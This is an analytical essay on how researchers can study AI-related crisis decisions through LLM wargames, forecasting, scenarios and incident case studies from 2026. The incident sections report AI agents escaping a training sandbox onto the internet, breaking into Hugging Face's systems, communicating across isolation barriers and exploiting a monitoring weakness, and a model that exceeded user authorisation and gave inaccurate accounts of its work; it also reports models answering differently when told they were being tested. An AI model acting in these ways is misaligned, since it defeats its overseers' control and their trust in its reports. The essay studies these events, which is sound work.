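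Each version was run only a few times. Suppose the last two versions, which differed in Red's objective, were run three times each, with nuclear strikes in all three runs with the objective and none without it. If the objective had no effect, a split that extreme, in either direction, would still occur by chance one time in ten. The test also differed from Payne's in that players described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu, and at first had no assigned goals. According to the reply, nobody knows which of these differences mattered.

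Payne's design somewhat supports the objectives explanation. The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory, and territory decided most games. The models couldn't see the scores, but they could see the territorial balance and may have worked out which actions gained territory. Making concessions could lose the game, so it is less surprising that no model made any.

However, Payne's results also show that the game cannot be the whole explanation. In the same scenario about the credibility of alliances, Claude and Gemini climbed to a strategic nuclear threat within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The rules and the stakes were the same, so the difference must come from the models or from chance. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training that rewards answers human raters like. (Panda and Reddie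 describe this as a theory of why models escalate, but Payne offers it mainly to explain why one of them held back.)

Evidence from other studies is also mixed. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which five models each ran eight countries for a simulated fortnight. All five escalated at first, even when the starting situation was neutral, which fits the training explanation. But these models also chose from a menu, this time with 27 actions. The models that Solopova and colleagues tested mostly justified their moves by appealing to stability, de-escalation and cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the training text makes models reason coercively in any game.

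Researchers could settle much of this by running games with and without an assigned objective, and with menus and with free moves, using several models in every combination. Running each of five models 20 times in each of the four combinations would take 400 games, which is practical with AI players. Running one model 400 times would not be enough, because every run would share that model's bias.

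### What validation would require

To justify using a model in place of people, researchers would need to show that its choices match people's choices in scenarios that are new to it. They should judge the model's rate of agreement against how often people agree with one another. A model that matches a group of experts 60 per cent of the time is nearly as good a guide as a second group of experts if the second group matches the first 65 per cent of the time, but a poor guide if the second group does so 90 per cent of the time. The model should also respond to changes as people do. To test whether a country that is behind in an AI race is more likely to attack, for example, researchers need to know that falling behind changes the model's choices in the same way as human players' choices, even if the model is more aggressive overall.

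A model's answers should also stay much the same when the question is reworded. Chupilkin's second version of his question added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Civilian casualties had mattered most to three models and now mattered most to 12. The models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the problem is not limited to older models. A researcher who had used only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the models weigh a war, and the results don't show which version is closer to how a president would decide.

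Language also matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English. Anyone who wants a model to play Chinese leaders would have to check whether Chinese instructions change its behaviour. The benchmark takes sensible precautions by repeating each question, shuffling the order of the answers and adding framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios.

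Finally, the tests must use cases that are absent from the training data. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares AI players' moves with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This is a useful check for absurd behaviour, but historians have written at length about many of those disputes, so a model can match the record by repeating it. Better tests would use crises that happened after a model's training ended, or human wargames whose results nobody has published. RAND could have models play Breakwater, its game about the US-China AI rivalry, before it releases a full account of what the human players did.

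A model that passed would be a good substitute for the people in the test, who would probably be students, analysts or former officials. Researchers would still have to show that those people make decisions the way presidents do. They would also have to repeat the tests often, because companies replace models quickly and can change them without notice. No test can include a decision about superintelligence, because nobody has made such a decision.

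### When leaders consult models

Model behaviour can matter even if it is nothing like human behaviour. Payne notes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI could support decisions in a crisis, though he says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. According to the reply in War on the Rocks, future decision-makers will be teams of people and AI. If that happens, a theory of how a president decides will have to account for what the model advised and whether the president followed that advice.

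The sensitivity to wording, a flaw in the method, could then also affect the decision itself. Two aides could describe the same crisis to the same model, one mentioning a deadline and the other not, and bring the president opposite advice. Experiments on trust in AI suggest that people sometimes change their minds after such advice, but those experiments tested quick judgements about aircraft. A wargame could be closer to a real crisis. Researchers could randomly assign human teams to receive advice from a model that tends to escalate, from one that tends to hold back, or from no model. Differences between the teams' decisions would show how much the choice of adviser matters, whether or not either model resembles a human being.

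## What can forecasts and scenarios say about unprecedented events?

Wargames begin with a scripted crisis, so they can't show how likely that crisis is. Forecasters try to estimate that probability, while scenario writers look for crises that nobody has prepared for. Both lack a past AI catastrophe to learn from and must decide how much weight to give that absence.

### What a clean record shows

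No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Suppose that every year carries the same probability p of nuclear war and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through n years without one is then

(1 − p)^n.

A common convention is to reject any value of p that gives the observed record less than a 5 per cent chance. The chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), which is about 0.05 when pn is 3. The upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 81 years, the bound is 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent a year.

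At that rate, a nuclear war within the next 50 years would be about 85 per cent likely. At 0.1 per cent a year, which also fits the record, it would be about 5 per cent likely. Ten more years without one would lower the upper bound only to 3.3 per cent a year.

The bound depends on the assumption that every year carries the same risk, but the danger in 1962 was surely greater than in 1992. That assumption fits AI even less well, because newer systems are usually more capable. If companies had trained 20 systems capable of great damage and none had caused a catastrophe, the upper bound of about 14 per cent per system would be a poor guide to the risk from the next one.

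For decisions, the number of opportunities, n, is unclear because someone has to judge what counts as an opportunity. No government is known to have gone to war to stop a rival's AI project. If leaders have had 100 real opportunities to do so, the upper bound on the probability of war is about 3 per cent per opportunity, but if they have had ten, it is about 26 per cent.

### The anthropic shadow

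Suppose that any nuclear war would have killed everyone. People looking back over 81 years would then find no nuclear war whether the risk had been 0.1 per cent a year or 3.7 per cent, because a war would have left no one to look back. On this argument, they can't infer from their clean record which risk they faced, and even the rule of three is too reassuring. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the anthropic shadow in 2010.

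Critics reply that survival is evidence of lower risk. If there were 1,000 worlds at each level of risk, about 922 of the safer worlds would still have people in them after 81 years, compared with about 47 of the more dangerous ones. Someone who knows only that she lives in one of the surviving worlds should be about 95 per cent confident that it is a safer one.

The disagreement is over whether people can learn from their own survival when they could not have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen and survives. He could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that the prisoner was alive beforehand and could have expected to die, unlike people born after a danger had passed. Leslie's example still seems to show that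 survival is some evidence about the danger, at least for people who lived through it.

The anthropic shadow matters only for catastrophes that would leave few or no observers. Most wars over AI would leave many observers, as would any loss of control that people eventually contained.

### How forecasters work and how to score them

Expert elicitation is a structured way of getting probabilities from people who know a subject. The researcher writes a question with a clear outcome, asks each expert separately, and usually takes the median of the answers. In the Delphi method, experts also see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. A Delphi study need not aim for agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used one to find the main tensions that experts see in European AI governance.

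Forecasting tournaments add a score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event 90 per cent scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event is 70 per cent likely and says so, she can expect

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

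If she exaggerates and says 100 per cent, she can expect 0.30.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works badly for very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 0.01 per cent. The first thinks the danger is 100 times as great, but their Brier scores will differ by only about 0.0001 if nothing happens and 0.02 if it does. By the rule of three, about 300 independent questions would have to resolve without a catastrophe before forecasts of 1 per cent began to look too high.

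The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. If no such catastrophe happens by then, that will do little to settle the disagreement, because the outcome is only 1.25 times as likely on the sceptics' forecast as on the concerned group's.

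Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking people to predict other people's judgements, but this can change the question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked members of its new expert panel what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030, and reported the answers as probabilities. A member who was certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" would have answered 25%, but should have given a 0% chance that most of the panel would choose it. FRI revised its report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

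### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that the institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. It rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Some participants were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

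Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
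| Actual score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same advance in language models lay behind all four failures, so they are not independent. The forecasters were not sceptical of technology in general. They expected direct air capture to collect at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, but it collected 0.01 million.

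Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

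Forecasts over a single year look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on four of five benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a test of cybersecurity skills. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth in 2025 and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Of these measures, public concern is the closest to politics, and the benchmark trends did not help predict it.

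### What FRI's panel expects now

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys every month, alongside superforecasters and the public. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May survey, which set a high bar for AGI by defining it as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050.

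Multiplying the medians (0.8 × 0.5) gives only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, though readers can easily mistake 2050 for the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Past errors suggest that the panel may still be underestimating the pace of progress. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

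The next survey, conducted in May and June, covered catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

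The figures for catastrophe deserve little trust as measurements of risk. In the 2022 tournament, the views of people who were accurate on short-term questions did not differ consistently from those of inaccurate people about risks by 2100, so there is no proven group of forecasters to consult. The survey is better evidence of what its panel believes. Those beliefs matter because theories of preventive war and AI races depend on leaders' views of how dangerous AI is, and the panel includes researchers and industry leaders whom governments might ask. However, the survey doesn't show how a president would interpret their answers.

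### From technology to decisions by governments

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about world politics, in a tournament sponsored in the early 2010s by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Many of those questions were about what a government would do within the next few months, so there is good evidence that superforecasters can forecast ordinary government decisions over short periods. There is little evidence about how well they forecast rare decisions, or any decision decades away.

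Test scores change in small steps, so forecasters can predict them by extending the trend. There is no such trend for a decision to attack a data centre, and the few people who know how close it is will keep quiet. Forecasters can also look skilled on rare decisions by always predicting that nothing will happen. FRI partly attributes the no-change rule's strong performance to this.

A single forecasting score can't distinguish early insight from a mistake. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page lists a question on whether a party to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran would begin restoring international sanctions by 31 December 2024. The crowd put the probability at 1 per cent, and no party did so by the deadline. Britain, France and Germany began the process in August 2025, eight months later. A forecaster who said 20 per cent would have scored worse than the crowd,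 even if she better understood where European policy was heading.

Using AI forecasters doesn't remove this limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI forecasters now roughly match superforecasters on its test. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the questions with known answers are skewed towards the shortest forecasting periods. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this comparison, but its objection applies equally to human forecasters.

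### Writing a question about a decision

A forecaster who asks whether the American government will halt the training of an advanced AI system by the end of 2027 must define "halt". It could mean a legal order, a private request that a company obeys, or a rule that makes training too expensive. The forecaster must also specify how long a halt has to last and who will judge whether it happened.

The exact wording of a forecasting question can decide its answer. FRI's panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models. A political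 scientist studying whether governments will interfere with AI companies would probably count it.

Secrecy also makes forecasting harder. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, which the Institute for Security and Technology produced with the forecasting platform Metaculus, asks whether the United States or China will have put an artificial neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028. The answer depends on what is public in 2038. The ten-year delay gives secrets time to come out, but forecasters must predict what the governments will disclose as well as what they will do, so a forecaster who is right about the decision could still be scored as wrong.

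Many of the most useful questions are conditional, such as whether the US government would halt a training run within six months of an AI incident that killed 50 people. Researchers can score the answer only if the incident happens. If they ask ten such questions, and each condition has a 5 per cent chance of being met, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the answers can be scored. FRI's forecasts for slow and rapid progress have the same weakness, since at most one of those scenarios will happen.

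A conditional forecast doesn't measure how much one event would cause another. If forecasters think a halt is 40 per cent likely after a deadly incident and 2 per cent likely otherwise, part of the gap may exist because rapid AI progress makes incidents more likely and could also alarm governments on its own. Researchers can still check whether such answers are consistent. If forecasters give the incident a 5 per cent chance, their overall probability of a halt should be 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 4 per cent. A forecaster who gives these estimates but says 15 per cent when asked directly is being inconsistent.

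### Imagining futures without probabilities

Scenario planners begin with a decision and ask what could make it turn out badly. They often pick the two uncertainties that matter most and combine them into four possible futures. For a proposed AI treaty, the uncertainties might be whether AI advances slowly or quickly and whether the United States and China are friendly or hostile. The planners describe how each future could come about, then ask whether the treaty would survive in it. A treaty that needs ten years of negotiation would fail in both futures where AI advances quickly. This is useful to know even if nobody can say how likely those futures are.

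Alexander Montgomery and Amy Nelson argue in *The Rise of the Futurists* (2020) that policymakers facing new technology often stop asking how probable an outcome is and concentrate on how bad it would be. Frightening scenarios then distract from likelier dangers, and detailed ones seem likelier than they are, as Plous found when he asked about nuclear war. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one meant keeping weapons ready to fire at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely.

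Fiction can have the same effect. President Clinton increased spending on biological defence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. The novel was a poor reason for the spending, though the spending may still have been justified.

People usually defend scenarios by saying that they explore possibilities and don't predict. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an explosion of machine intelligence, so that policymakers can test policies against a range of futures. This defense answers the objection that the scenarios are improbable, but not the objection that readers will treat them as probable anyway. Researchers could test whether readers do so by asking officials how likely they think various outcomes are, giving some of them one vivid scenario and others five varied ones, and then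 asking again.

Montgomery and Nelson still support using scenarios. They also fault officials who think in probabilities for treating small risks as zero, as American agencies did with warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They recommend that experts write varied scenarios that change as little as possible about the present. That rule is harder to defend for AI. A 2020 scenario in which an AI model escaped its developer's sandbox, as an OpenAI model did in 2026, would probably have broken the rule. Forecasters who stayed close to the present also predicted AI progress poorly.

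Researchers can combine forecasts and scenarios by breaking a scenario into smaller events that forecasters can judge. *Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a project that asked a crowd of forecasters specific, near-term questions based on broad scenarios. If the early steps of a scenario happen, officials have reason to take the rest more seriously.

### Putting a price on imagined disasters

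*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more formal way to combine scenarios and forecasts. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. The method is meant to help people imagine catastrophes in the third group and then estimate how much they would cost.

An organisation, such as an insurer, charity or government agency, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe and sends it to a separate group of insurance underwriters, who estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for real events. The organisation combines the two sets of figures, publishes the story and the result, and starts again with a new story.

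Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI accidents happen twice a year and cost $50 million each, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. The underwriters give an imagined attack a 0.5 per cent annual chance and a cost of $40 billion, which adds $200 million. A 5 per cent chance would add $2 billion. In both cases, most of the total depends on the least certain number, the chance of an attack, and nobody has claims data that would show which estimate is better.

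The US Treasury has set a partial precedent by asking insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. But the insurers only have to estimate the damage, which they can work out from property values and wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues also want a probability, which is much harder to supply.

The estimate depends on judgement even before the underwriters see the stories, because the writers choose which disasters to describe and may favour dramatic or familiar ones. Someone must also decide whether two stories concern the same risk, since the method averages the losses from stories about one kind of catastrophe and adds up the losses from different kinds. Two attacks with expected losses of $200 million a year each therefore contribute a total of $200 million if they are versions of one risk, and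 $400 million if they are separate.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical of a gripping story. This is a sensible answer to Montgomery and Nelson's worry, though it works only if underwriters resist vivid stories better than other people do. The mathematical case for the method is weaker than it looks because it treats the underwriters' own estimate as the correct one. An analyst who ignores imagined disasters will underestimate the risk by that standard, but if the underwriters' estimate is far too high, hers could be closer to the truth.

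The method also depends on predictions about human decisions. In one of the stories, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it through New York subway cars from 7.30 am. The authorities close the subway at 9.30, after 5,000 people have ridden in those cars. To estimate the damage from such an attack, an underwriter has to judge how soon officials would recognise it and whether they would shut down the subway during rush hour.

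## What can be learned from AI incidents and the decisions that followed?

After a real incident, researchers can sometimes find out how quickly officials responded, which an underwriter can only guess for an imagined attack. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system alerted OpenAI 15 minutes after an agent in training got onto the internet on 20 September 2026, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Wargames and surveys can't supply such facts because their participants aren't risking a real product. But AI companies control most of what outsiders learn about such incidents, and none of the known ones has been a catastrophe.

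### Learning from one event or none

Organisations had to learn from rare events long before AI companies existed. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines two ways to do this: studying one event more closely and simulating events that did not happen.

Studying an event closely means recording more of it, hearing from people who saw different parts of it, and examining the small decisions as well as the outcome. OpenAI's response in September involved at least four decisions: ending the training run, halting other work, telling the public and starting again. A researcher can ask who made each one and what they knew. This teaches more than knowing only that OpenAI paused, although the four decisions are not independent observations, since the same few executives probably made most of them.

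Simulation can start from a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, or from a hypothetical history, in which people change one detail of what happened and work out what would have followed. An obvious change to the September incident is to remove the alert. This is realistic because in October METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. But nobody knows how long the agent would have stayed online without the alert, and people who construct such a history can easily choose the ending that suits them.

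March and colleagues also distinguish agreeing on what an event meant from being right about it. An organisation needs some agreement before it can act, but its members can agree on the wrong lesson. After a rare event, years may pass before they see evidence of the mistake.

### Does a near miss show danger or safety?

March and colleagues point out that when a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that the airline's planes nearly collide and that its pilots know how to avoid collisions.

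Suppose executives estimate a 10 per cent chance that a model will escape during a training run, and a 50 per cent chance that an escape would end in disaster. Their estimate of the overall risk is then 0.10 × 0.50, or 5 per cent. If a model escapes and does no lasting harm, the escape is a reason to raise the first estimate, and the harmless outcome is a reason to lower the second.

How much each figure should change depends on how much evidence supported it. If the 10 per cent was based on about ten runs, Bayes' rule raises it to about 18 per cent. If the 50 per cent was little more than a guess, it falls to about 33 per cent, and the overall risk rises to 6 per cent. But if the 10 per cent was based on 100 runs, it rises only to 11 per cent, and the overall risk falls below 4 per cent. The same near miss should therefore worry a company that knew little about how often models escape, but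 reassure one that already had a well-supported estimate. Neither company should relax if its next model is more capable, because that model might do more harm after the same escape.

Near misses seem to reassure people even when they shouldn't. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager whose decisions had led to a successful space mission, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one. In another experiment, participants chose how much risk to take with a simulated Mars rover. They all received the same data on failures, but the group that also read about near misses felt safer and took more risk.

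Both groups had the same failure data, so the difference is hard to defend as sensible learning unless participants doubted the data. An AI company's executives have a better excuse for treating a lucky escape as evidence of safety, because they have no reliable failure rate to start from. The lack of a reliable rate also makes it harder for anyone else to show that they are wrong.

The wording of an incident report may also matter. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The paper counts a good outcome as a near miss only if it depended on chance, which excludes last-minute rescues. September's incident is hard to classify by that standard, because OpenAI's monitoring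 worked but the agent may also have had little tendency to do damage. A company reporting such an incident has an obvious reason to credit its safeguards.

*Learning in a noisy world* proposes a negotiation study with 800 people and predicts that they will learn less from a lucky success than from an unlucky failure. If the prediction holds outside negotiation, an AI company would be slow to learn from a reckless shortcut that happened to work.

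### Are accidents unavoidable in complex systems?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some organisations will have accidents however hard they try to learn. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable, though they may be rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes the next, leaving little time to intervene. Safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed as a late safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

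Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that run dangerous systems with few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. They attributed the low accident rate to backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and rules that let whoever sees a danger act on it, so that even a junior sailor can stop a landing on an aircraft carrier.

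Perrow's followers would ask how a configuration error and an agent looking for a way out combined to defeat the company's barriers in the September incident. High-reliability theorists would ask why the run continued for more than two hours after the alert, and whether the person who received the alert had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI's later tests offer some support for both theories. Its agents moved between systems and found ways to communicate across barriers that should have isolated them, which is the kind of hidden interaction Perrow described. But the company also reported improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

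The theories are difficult to test against each other, because Perrow's supporters can attribute a clean record to luck, and their opponents can say that any organisation that had an accident was not highly reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American record of avoiding accidental nuclear war. He found many near misses within that apparent success and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better. Another reason to doubt the hopeful theory for AI is that companies keep replacing the systems they are trying to control, whereas carrier crews practise thousands of similar landings.

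In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan explains how people can gradually come to accept a danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts, because rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. After years studying the documents, Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed the safety rules. Many people had blamed them for knowingly breaking those rules to keep to the schedule, and she had at first expected to find misconduct too. Engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights, analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return made the damage look more normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

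The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters rightly advised against flying in such cold. Their evidence looked inconclusive because they concentrated on flights with damaged seals, some of which had taken place in warm weather. This selection effect hid their best argument, which emerged when the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four of the coldest flights and on only three of the other 20. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 0.3 per cent.

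Vaughan could trace these judgements only because NASA had written them down before the disaster. Researchers can rarely do the same for AI companies, but they can come fairly close with one decision from 2026.

### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic's original policy contained only an implicit promise to pause, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it removed the promise on 24 February 2026.

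Anthropic gave several reasons. Its test results had become ambiguous because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It said the political climate had turned against regulation. It also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of security "currently not possible". It said it had rejected the option of defining the future safeguards so loosely that complying would be easy.

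*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a personal account by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next danger thresholds within two years, and the employee saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then without a pause that might last years. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities. The employee doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements because of this pressure, but a promise intended to make the company careful had still given its staff a reason to find less risk. The claim is more credible because companies seldom admit such things, although it also helps to justify a change the employee had pushed for over about a year.

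The account also describes alternatives. Anthropic could have waited until the last possible moment, in case the ambitious safeguards proved achievable, or it could have drafted the new policy and held it in reserve until the company needed to invoke an escape clause. The employee objected that staff would then have had two incompatible plans, and that dropping the promise just as it became burdensome would have taught other companies that they can scrap such promises when keeping them is inconvenient.

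Anthropic's explanations do not quite match. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The employee says that weak regulation was not new and that the main reason was to correct design flaws. Process tracing could help distinguish these explanations. Drafts from early 2025 containing complaints about distorted risk assessments would support the employee's account, while a burst of redrafting just after a rival's advance would support the competitive explanation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which shows that the drafters had rivals in mind but not how much rivals influenced them. The company's list of versions includes marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions but none for February's.

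The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. That looks like the normalisation of deviance, but Vaughan's work is also a reason not to guess motives from such a pattern, because most of the NASA managers who kept accepting more damage sincerely believed their reasons.

The employee also predicted that no frontier AI company would, on its own, pause or significantly slow development because of a policy like this one. This prediction is unusually useful because it came before the year's main incidents.

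### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The August pause followed, and Heath reported that OpenAI was also shifting resources towards safety.

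OpenAI acted faster in September. The pause that ended on 1 October had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune, so it began on or about the day of the incident. It covered evaluations and the use of tools as well as training. The company may have learned how to respond from the July incident, but the September one was also simpler, since OpenAI's own monitors caught the agent and nobody had to work out who was responsible. OpenAI was also under public scrutiny by then. With only two incidents, we can't tell which of these factors mattered most.

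Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but agents might still have been able to use a harder one. Outsiders learned of the incident on 25 September, and of the resumption more than three weeks after it happened. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs OpenAI reported to them. Outsiders therefore know how long OpenAI paused, but not whether its systems were safe enough to resume or whether it had decided in advance what would be safe enough.

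OpenAI also decided in September not to go ahead with the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. No incident forced this decision. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. According to Mint, Astra was not the model in the September incident. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had made the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and a more persistent model may be more likely to carry on without permission.

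Jain usefully identifies what OpenAI had to balance, but doesn't say what standard the model had to meet for release or whether anyone proposed releasing it to a few customers first. News headlines also differed on what OpenAI had decided. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) describes a cancellation, while in Rai's headline OpenAI shelved the model, and in Mint's it paused the release. A researcher who compiled a data set of pauses from headlines would code the same event in different ways.

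### What had happened by December

At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord became more specific on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would only "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date. None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so the accord was then evidence only of what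 companies were willing to promise. Researchers can check compliance once the dates pass, but they should write down now what would count, because a company could satisfy the wording by hiring an auditor and giving it little access.

Anthropic went further on its own. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei said that no particular security or safety risk had prompted the six-week delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argues for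 slowing it down.

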